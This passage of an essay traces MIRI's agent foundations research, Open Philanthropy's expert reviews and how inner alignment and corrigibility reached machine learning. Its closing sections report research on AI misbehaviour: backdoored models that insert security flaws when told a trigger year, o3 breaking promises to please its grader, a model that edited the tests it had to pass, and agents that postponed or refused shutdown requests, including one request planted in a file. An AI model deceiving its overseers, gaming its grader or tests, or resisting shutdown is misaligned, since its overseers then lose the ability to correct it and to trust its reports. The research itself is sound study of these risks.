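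Bloem then tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, without further training. Guessing blindly among 256 possible characters gives a score of 8 bits per character, and lower is better. Every model scored below 8 on every dataset. On the real text and code, they also did much better than a simple statistical model that counted how often each character followed others in the same passage. Larger networks did better than smaller ones.

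The networks did worse on most of the artificial puzzles. One consisted of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order. Half the characters are predictable, so a perfect predictor would score 0.5 bits per character, but the networks didn't solve it. Bloem acknowledged that a truly universal predictor would solve this easily, and that the method only approximates the theory.

In a further test, Bloem trained one of the networks on real data, either Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same final performance as a network that started from scratch, but got there around a million strings sooner. That saving doesn't count the 20 million artificial strings it had already trained on. If each string takes the same compute to train on, the network would have to be reused about 20 times to save as much compute as its earlier training took, not counting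 the compute used to generate the artificial strings.

The result is modest, but it weakens Dewey's objection. Solomonoff described an ideal that nobody can compute, and about sixty years later it led to a method that works on real text. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites Bloem's study and a newer one on pretraining without data.

Bloem's study is much weaker support for MIRI's research. It doesn't cite logical induction, and it is about predicting characters, not about what an AI wants. Its method also makes AI easier to train, the kind of side effect MIRI worried about when it decided to keep its results private. Bloem warned that if the method works at scale, a shortage of data may no longer limit the growth of AI. Rice and Manheim list this danger among the objections to agent foundations, and report that Wei Dai gave it as a reason for giving up decision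 theory research.

Researchers could test logical induction in a similar way. They could ask language models for probabilities about calculations too long for the models to carry out, then measure how much simple trading programs could earn by betting against the answers. If a model gives 30% to "the result is even" and 50% to "the result is odd", a trader can bet on both for 80 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. If these profits shrank steadily as models improved, the market criterion would describe something about real reasoners. If they didn't, the theorem would still be true, since it allows for bad probabilities on any finite number of days, but people would have less reason to think it explains how real systems handle uncertainty.

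## Is experts' lack of interest evidence against the work?

Funders couldn't determine by experiment whether MIRI's theorems were worth paying for, so they had to ask experts. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, and most of the experts were unimpressed. MIRI had predicted this reaction and said it was likely whether or not the research had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were very weak evidence about the research's progress.

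### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four were about uncertainty in mathematics: "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence", an unfinished draft called "Optimal Predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up. The fifth was about software that reasons about its own reasoning.

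Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each written paper. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student outside the organization. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it after hearing about it in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. After the reviews were in, Dewey, two colleagues and the technical advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

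The outside reviewers judged whether the work was new, correct and significant, and how long someone else would need to get the same results. The advisers mainly judged whether it would make AI safer. All four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 agenda that started from problems close to existing machine learning. They knew far more about safety than a typical professor, but they had already chosen a different approach.

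### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy summed up the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Gregory Lewis, who otherwise took the review as bad news about MIRI, thought this comparison was unfair because the review covered only a selection of papers.

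The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that solving them was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the strongest AI systems all use deep learning, so this now looks like their most important judgement.

The paper about self-reasoning software was the exception. It dealt with the tiling problem, in which a program that builds a new version of itself can trust only one with weaker axioms than its own. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this kind of trust in HOL, a proof-checking system. Each extra layer of trust requires another assumption that very large infinite sets exist. A user who wants the program to update itself a hundred times can make a hundred such assumptions at the start.

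In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". They expected real AI systems to use logic only when it was helpful, and thought there were probably easier ways around the problem.

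The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" were cooler. One outside reviewer, who was working on making good decisions with limited computing power, couldn't see why anyone would want these particular properties. The reviewer also objected that the algorithm was extraordinarily slow, and that someone who had to act early couldn't tell how close its current probability was to its final one. After looking at two or three other MIRI papers, "not very carefully", the reviewer concluded that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area.

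An adviser thought researchers could easily get stronger results by studying a real system such as AlphaGo. If the program can win from one position, and can reach that position from an earlier one with a single move of its own, it should rate the earlier position as winning too. Researchers could study how consistent its evaluations become with more search or training. Like the question in MIRI's paper, this would be a question about logical relationships.

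"Asymptotic Convergence" did worst. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with enough mathematics could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write a correct proof.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. It made the grant to support unusual approaches in case its own judgement was wrong, to reward MIRI for explaining the alignment problem early, and to compensate staff for the time they had spent on the review. According to MIRI (2016), this was still the largest grant the institute had received.

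### What MIRI had predicted

Before the papers went out, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares how reviewers would react. Soares estimated the chances that an outside reviewer would find each paper bad, "meh" or good, but warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers. "Inductive Coherence" was then called "Uniform Coherence".

| Paper | Bad / meh / good | What the outside reviewers thought |
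|---|---|---|
| Uniform Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One uninterested, one "not extremely impressed" |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both critical, and both doubted parts of the proof |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| Self-reasoning in HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | Favourable |

Open Philanthropy published five of the outside reviews, two for each of the first two papers and one for the last. Soares's numbers imply an expected total of about 0.7 good reviews among these five, and there was one. He was about right overall, but the good review was for a paper he had given only a 10% chance of getting one.

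He also expected people to accept the mathematics of "Uniform Coherence" but wonder whether it was hard and what it was for, which is close to what happened. But he said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" was wrong. One reviewer found several problems in the proof and said its validity "cannot be established", though it could probably be repaired. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications.

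Soares was too hopeful about how the advisers would judge the work. He gave a 45% chance that an adviser would rate "Uniform Coherence" as good progress by MIRI's own standards, and only a 20% chance that an adviser would consider it important for AI risk. The adviser whose review Open Philanthropy published thought that even if the underlying problem was real, the paper did little to address it. The two advisers who reviewed the HOL paper rated its progress more highly, but neither thought it especially promising for safety.

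MIRI's correct forecast of bad reviews isn't evidence that its work is good, because someone who knew their papers were weak could have made the same forecast. The forecast does show that MIRI didn't invent its explanation after reading the reviews, and it gives a rough idea of how often MIRI expected good work to disappoint people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this. In comments that he wrote before the reviews and that Soares published, he held that progress in AI safety mostly meant getting clearer about concepts. For example, people used to joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, because an AI with a goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Stuart Armstrong then proposed "utility indifference", adjusting the AI's goals so that it doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. Armstrong's first version didn't work at all, but Yudkowsky still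 considered it a lot of progress, because anyone who had seen it would know there was an unsolved problem and wouldn't "walk directly into the whirling razor blades".

On this view, it was a mistake to ask how long a graduate student would need to reproduce a result, because the most useful ideas look easy afterwards. The HOL paper impressed the reviewers most and probably took the rarest skills, so their praise is weak evidence about what Yudkowsky valued. But his explanation doesn't account for the review of "Inductive Coherence", because that adviser did look for an insight that would help people think about other problems and didn't find one.

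The choice of papers may also have hurt MIRI. Soares regarded "Uniform Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as one result, because he cared about how hard their methods were to combine. He had suggested a paper on how players in a game can reason about opponents as complicated as themselves, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

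### Did the reviewers understand the work?

Much depends on whether the experts rejected MIRI's ideas or misunderstood them. The reviews contain evidence of both.

The experts mostly understood the mathematics. The reviewer who found gaps in "Asymptotic Convergence" must have read the proof closely. But the reviewer also asked why the paper had left out the simplest method, which gives each forecaster less weight as its mistakes add up and then averages their predictions. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, the answers arrive in ever larger groups, so the latest group always outweighs the earlier ones. The reviewer had either missed the point of the example or found it too unclear to follow. Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be.

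The advisers were much less sure why MIRI wanted these theorems. In the reviews, one adviser wrote that the "Inductive Coherence" paper didn't even suggest that it was about safety. The same adviser thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result and misjudged it. Another guessed at several reasons MIRI might care about uncertainty in mathematics. Soares agreed with most of them but said they missed his main reason, which was that choosing a good action is itself a problem of working out the consequences of facts you already have.

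Sometimes a reviewer understood a result but wanted something different. One outside reviewer complained that an algorithm would take an enormous amount of time to run. Soares answered that earlier ideal methods couldn't run on any computer, so an algorithm that could run in principle was an advance. Both statements are true, but the two disagreed about whether this kind of advance was worth having.

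At least one adviser came close to MIRI's own view. After criticising "Inductive Coherence", the adviser said it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had found two ideas of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile them, and could imagine being more excited if that led somewhere. It did lead to logical induction, so an outsider could see what was promising about the work, but only by looking beyond the paper under review.

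### Dewey's argument from missing advocates

In 2017 Dewey explained in more detail why he still doubted MIRI's research. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings they couldn't describe. But he would have expected more AI researchers to champion the work if it were very promising. He thought that even researchers with different tastes should recognise good basic science, and that a theory that applied to current AI would interest the people who build it.

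Dewey considered whether MIRI was just bad at communicating with academics. Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style made mainstream researchers more dismissive, and that some avoided safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. Dewey accepted that this explained part of the indifference, but gave two reasons for thinking it didn't explain all of it.

One was that the reviewers' descriptions of the papers seemed thoughtful and generally accurate. People who had dismissed MIRI for social reasons would probably have written cruder reviews. Dewey was only moderately confident of this for the outside reviewers, whom he hardly knew. He had talked to the advisers at length, and their opinion was probably the biggest influence on his view.

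His other reason was that some of MIRI's ideas had caught on. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing papers on how to specify an AI's values and how to build one that accepts correction. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. MIRI had promoted these topics too, so its reputation can't fully explain why agent foundations attracted so little interest.

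This comparison is useful because it holds the institute constant, but it doesn't hold constant how hard the topic is to explain. Most people can see why an AI should let its owner correct it, while very few have worried about the probability of an unproved theorem. An important idea that is hard to explain would attract less interest than the off switch, and so would an unimportant idea.

Dewey found a counterexample to his own argument in MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure this work was a major advance in philosophy, based mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously examined it, and on the lack of good objections. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, but he blamed this on poor communication and social barriers, and continued to believe the work was good.

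He didn't extend this excuse to the rest of agent foundations, because he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had examined that work closely and been convinced by it. This distinction is sensible, and it implies that the opinions of the few people who have studied a piece of work matter much more than the number who ignore it.

### From 20% to 10%

Dewey gave about a 20% chance that MIRI's kind of research would significantly help AI researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI first became possible, assuming the research became very mature and people did relatively little other alignment research. His estimate fell to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account, and he thought this was the right number to use for decisions.

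The main competitor was an approach based on Christiano's ideas, in which people train an AI to reason in ways that they demonstrate or approve of. If people would endorse every step of its reasoning, the AI should rarely make a terrible decision. Dewey thought this approach fitted current AI much better and left little for MIRI's theories to add. Wei Dai replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because far fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano thought his ideas were easier to criticise, because he was already writing some of them as code.

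Neither of Dewey's numbers is the chance that MIRI's papers were good, since a correct and original theory could still arrive too late or apply to the wrong kind of AI. He thought 1% was too low a chance to give to MIRI's staff being closer to the truth than he was, because they had thought about AI risk for a long time and had a good record. A 10% chance that the research would be useful was enough for him to want someone to continue it, especially as other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this.

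Soares's reply was mostly about why the research mattered. He was less worried about errors nobody could foresee than about early design choices that look minor and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws. Soares didn't think an advanced AI would need perfect code. He thought its builders were most likely to fail by getting stuck, either because they couldn't make the AI work or because they could see it was misaligned but didn't know how to fix it.

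Dewey had also argued that AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with a search through possible plans, had done little for real AI. Soares agreed, but thought this was because AIXI combined ideas that the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better example of useful theory. But people know that work was useful because engineers and scientists have since used it. MIRI's work had no such record, so Dewey still had to rely on what experts thought of it.

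*Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a 2020 summary of the public debate, says it isn't even clear what the two sides disagreed about. This makes an unenthusiastic review harder to interpret, because the expert may be rejecting a claim that MIRI never made.

### How much should a cool review count?

Bayes' rule lets a reader weigh a cool review in the same way as a failed explanation, this time using one of Soares's own forecasts. Suppose the reader gives a 50% chance that a paper made real progress. Soares's forecast for "Uniform Coherence" gave an 80% chance of a bad or "meh" response from an outside reviewer, and he believed the work was real progress. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by papers that made no progress 95% of the time. The 50% and the 95% are only illustrative. After one cool review, the chance that the paper made progress is

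(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

This is hardly any change from 50%, because reviewers in this example dislike nearly everything.

The calculation changes if the reader knows that the reviewer understood both the theorem and the reason for wanting it. Soares expected such reviewers to be easier to convince. He said he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about the problem, understood the result, and still thought the two were unrelated. Suppose, again for illustration, that such reviewers are unimpressed by real progress only 30% of the time. One unimpressed reviewer should then lower the reader's confidence from 50% to 24%. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the reviewer understood, confidence should fall to about 37%.

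Several unenthusiastic reviews are stronger evidence than one. Five of the weak kind would lower a reader's confidence in the work from 50% to about 30% if the reviewers' reactions were independent. But reviewers with the same training may all miss the same point, so the fifth review adds less evidence than the first.

Dewey's opinion that the reviewers understood the work therefore matters more than how many disliked it. The published reviews only partly support him. They are good evidence that "Asymptotic Convergence" was a minor result, and Soares agreed that it was. They are weaker evidence against the wider programme, because several reviewers weren't sure what it was trying to do.

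### One convert

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and the machine-learning community in general considered this person outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found no similarly qualified person who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

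This was roughly the evidence Dewey had been missing, an expert who had examined the research and been convinced by it. But Open Philanthropy's other advisers didn't all change their minds, and on balance their opinions still left it sceptical of the research. It was now more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

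MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* put the new support at $1.25 million a year, about half of what MIRI conservatively expected it could spend. In 2020 Open Philanthropy granted another $7.7 million, although it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of a 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year for two years. The yearly rate had more than tripled since 2017 without any announced change in what experts thought of the research, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to their opinion.

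The favourable review does refute the idea that nobody with high standing in machine learning could see value in MIRI's mathematics. How much more it proves depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked. Using the same illustrative numbers, suppose a good paper impresses a reviewer 20% of the time and a paper without progress does so 5% of the time. If Open Philanthropy had asked one expert at random and got a favourable answer, a reader who started at 50% should move to 80%. If it had asked ten independent experts about the same paper and only one was impressed, the reader should move to 46%, about the same as after a single unfavourable review.

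Open Philanthropy didn't publish the favourable review, so outsiders can't tell whether the expert expected logical induction to help align an AI or only admired it as mathematics. A published argument that it would help with alignment would have been more useful to other experts than another endorsement, because they could have checked it.

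## What became of MIRI's closed research and of the ideas it published

The reviewers of 2016 could only guess where MIRI's research would lead, but ten years later some of the results are known. MIRI gave up on its main private programme in 2020. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers took up two problems that MIRI had described in public, inner alignment and corrigibility, and began testing real AI systems for them. MIRI's critics could fairly call this good evidence for their side, although the private and published work differed in more than secrecy.

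### What happened to the private research

In its 2018 update, MIRI was optimistic about its private search for an alternative to gradient descent. None of its leaders expected the research to die out soon, and some hoped it would eventually help with every basic problem in aligning an AI that carries out limited tasks. They also thought good engineers could now speed up the work, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In a fundraising appeal that November, MIRI (2018) reported that it had hired two of the ten new researchers it wanted by the end of 2019 and still considered ten achievable.

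MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the research had made less concrete progress than MIRI had expected and that MIRI was scaling it back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the research. Soares still had some hope for the theory.

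Bensinger later reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. As he understood them, they thought MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to help before someone built an extremely powerful AI.

In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee, speaking personally, judged the results more harshly. They called the research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". They dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so they may have meant the final phase of the closed research or a later project.

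MIRI expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, and it later reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020 (MIRI, 2024). These figures imply a total of roughly $17 million to $19 million from 2018 to 2020. That money paid for everything the institute did, but the private research was its largest focus.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) then announced a new top priority of public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

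MIRI also announced that its agent foundations team, which had published much of its work, would leave at the end of June 2024, and that Garrabrant and his colleagues would work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but increasingly doubted that this kind of research would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's work and said it had considered other arrangements, such as handling the team's money while letting it run itself. Abram Demski, a member of the team, said more plainly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski had by then been out of work for a little over a month and was asking readers for monthly donations.

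One reader of the announcement was surprised that MIRI would want to pause AI development but not pay for the research that a pause was meant to leave time for. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

### Too hard, too slow or too isolated?

The private programme may have failed because the problem was too hard. Gradient descent is the basis of every leading AI system, and MIRI wanted something that would apply just as broadly and also be easy to understand. Most attempts at something so ambitious would fail, however the researchers organised themselves.

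For the same reason, we can learn little about secrecy from the failure. Suppose a project like this succeeds 10% of the time if researchers publish as they go, and 5% if they work in private. Secrecy then does serious harm, because it halves the chance of success. But the project fails 90% of the time in the open and 95% in private, so a single failure hardly helps us tell whether secrecy did harm.

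MIRI explained its decision to stop more in terms of time. Soares said that the field was working to a deadline, and that research moving too slowly should give way to projects with a real chance of affecting the first human-level AI. This explains why MIRI stopped, but not why the research was slow. MIRI had adopted secrecy partly because it expected to move faster that way. After working there, Demski had the impression that secret research is significantly slower, because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. Demski also found it hard to see how secret results would do any good. People at MIRI assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but it was never clear to Demski what that would be.

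This is first-hand evidence for the third explanation, that isolation removed correction, but it is one researcher's impression, and others at MIRI disagreed. The critics' prediction was also only partly right. They had warned that a closed group might stay wrong for years without noticing, as Eddington did until his death. MIRI's leaders noticed within about four years that the work wasn't succeeding, and said so in public. During the pandemic, many of the researchers had been living and working together in small rural groups. MIRI thought this had helped them test ideas and change course faster, and named the decision to drop the programme as the biggest such change. However, the leaders couldn't say what had gone wrong, and outsiders who knew the research might have been able to tell them.

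The agent foundations team offers a rough comparison, because it also worked at MIRI but published far more. Its sponsors also lost hope because progress was too slow for them, which counts against blaming secrecy for the private programme's slow pace. But Demski could leave and continue working on tiling agents in public, and he planned to open many research calls to anyone who wanted to listen, whereas nobody outside MIRI can continue the private programme without access to its results.

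MIRI could help settle the question by releasing its old notes and code, if it now considers them safe. Specialists in optimization and programming languages could then look for where the research stalled. If they quickly found a mistake in its basic assumptions, isolation would be the most likely explanation. If they accepted the assumptions but got stuck in the same places, the problem was probably too hard. If they made steady progress, MIRI probably ran out of time.

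Old forecasts would also be useful. The employee who defended the research push in the MIRI discussion said that when people at MIRI give a project a certain chance of working out, they seem to be about right. An outsider could check this against a dated list of projects and estimates. The employee was answering a donor who asked how to judge future projects from past ones, and admitted to having no comparison that would help an outsider do so.

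### How inner alignment reached machine learning

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal that its developers used in training. Developers can choose a good goal and still fail, because training responds only to the system's behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. MIRI's comparison of gradient descent with natural selection was an early statement of this problem.

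In the month it explained its secrecy policy, MIRI announced a forthcoming public paper called "The Inner Alignment Problem", by Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and three others. The same five researchers published "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" in 2019, so the idea of inner alignment came from the part of MIRI's work that stayed open.

The 2019 paper described the problem in terms that machine-learning researchers could recognise. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well. Some of those settings might make the network a planner, which has an objective of its own and looks for actions that achieve it. If the planner's objective and the training objective recommend the same actions during training, the scores will not show that the objectives differ. In the worst case, which the paper called deceptive alignment,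 the system understands that it is in training. It behaves well so that its developers won't change it, and stops when it no longer needs to.

Other researchers soon restated the problem without the planner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from 2022, in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both goals had produced the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it.

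Researchers call this "goal misgeneralization", and the coin study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. The new version of the problem was much easier to study, because anyone could move the coin and watch what happened without having to decide whether the network contained a planner. But the experiment didn't involve deception, which was the most worrying part of the 2019 paper.

Machine-learning researchers already knew, independently of MIRI, that a system can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018 medical researchers showed that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. This was a useful clue in its training data but not a sign of disease. The 2019 paper added that the wrong reason might be a goal, and that a capable enough system would have a motive to conceal it.

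Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and continued to work on the idea there. In 2024 he and many colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The work made it possible to experiment on something like deceptive alignment, but the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately and had not shown that ordinary training would produce it.

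### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a model that nobody had given a hidden goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained this way learns to do what its developers want or what it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone because the two usually match.

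They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, describing a fictional situation. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. They trained one copy of the model on each version and gave both copies the same test. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, so they gave the model no examples of AI behaviour to copy.

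The main honesty test gave the model a programming task that required a certain editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
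|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change is clearer in terms of odds. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version of the model recalled that the leaders treated any lie as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an incomplete task, so it decided to make the promise and break it.

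The late version might have been better at absorbing the documents. To check, the researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the preferences of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law against one another. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little, as we would expect if training had made it more sensitive to the grader in particular.

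The researchers also tested the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or the leaders, and the method usually identified whom each copy was trained to please. It did worst on the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Redwood Research, another safety group, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests it had to pass. In a simple coding exercise, changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

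The evidence about honesty is impressive for such a difficult question, but it comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The researchers also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no interest in the grader, they couldn't be sure whether it had none or the documents had failed.

Højmark and colleagues credit the 2019 paper for the idea of deceptive alignment. They also cite it for the distinction between a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect some other goal. Their measurement can't distinguish the two, since both would follow the grader. The difference was very important to the 2019 paper's argument because only the second model would do something else given the chance.

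The concept also shifted a little between the 2019 definition and the experiment. A model that optimizes only for the grader's approval is arguably pursuing exactly what the training rewarded. On a strict reading of that definition, it might even count as inner aligned, although it breaks promises its developers want it to keep. The experiment therefore addresses a related but different question, which is probably more useful to a company deciding whether to trust its model.

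### How corrigibility reached machine learning

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being shut down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term to the research literature in a 2015 workshop paper. They wanted an AI that would shut down when someone pressed a button, wouldn't stop people from pressing it, and wouldn't press it itself or trick someone else into pressing it. Any new AI it built had to meet the same conditions. They examined several designs, including versions of Armstrong's utility indifference, and found none that met all these conditions.

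Before MIRI's paper, Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 had raised the worry that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off. Alex Turner and colleagues published theorems formalizing a version of this worry at NeurIPS in 2021. Turner is the TurnTrout who commented on MIRI's secrecy policy.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and reach one of three other final states. If we choose its goal at random, without favouring any of the four states, it will prefer shutting down a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of possible goals give it a reason to stay on. With 99 other states instead of three, 99% of possible goals would give it a reason to stay on.

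At Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell looked for a reason why a machine might want people to keep control. Their 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game", makes the machine uncertain about what people want. Imagine a robot that is considering some action. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is

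0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But it can also tell its owner what it plans to do and leave the switch alone. An owner who always judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. This reason is weaker if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40%. In this example, the robot defers only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that was 99% sure of its plan would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

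The Berkeley researchers made the problem much easier for others to work on by reducing a long list of requirements to a small game with an exact answer and publishing it at a major AI conference. But they gave up MIRI's goal of an AI that would accept correction even if its designers had given it the wrong goals. The robot in the game accepts correction because it is unsure what its owner wants and trusts the owner's judgement. If it becomes confident enough in a wrong idea of what people want, it stops accepting correction when correction is most needed.

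### What language models do when someone tells them to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the difficulty in 2024 as a puzzle for decision theorists, and later helped test language models for it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2015 paper when defining the "shutdown problem" and cites the Berkeley game as one attempt to solve it.

Their method can turn almost any recording of an AI agent at work into a test. They cut the recording at some point, insert a request to shut down, and ask a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request is genuine. The researchers combined 50 recordings from each of three collections of programming work with six requests, ten positions in each recording and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

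Most models stopped nearly every time. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repairs; 1.4% in SWE-chat, which contains real conversations with programmers; and 3.6% in Terminal-Bench 2, in which the agent types commands into a computer. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliance in SWE-chat. In one example, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request but postponed shutting down because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another, Kimi was told that the budget was nearly used up and that it should stop, but it decided to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out. In Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for carrying on was that the request seemed suspicious.

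The researchers also ran tests in which the models had no way to check a signature. In some of these, they planted a false shutdown request inside a file that the model had to read, so the right response was to ignore it. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the request | Failed to stop when it couldn't check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
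| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

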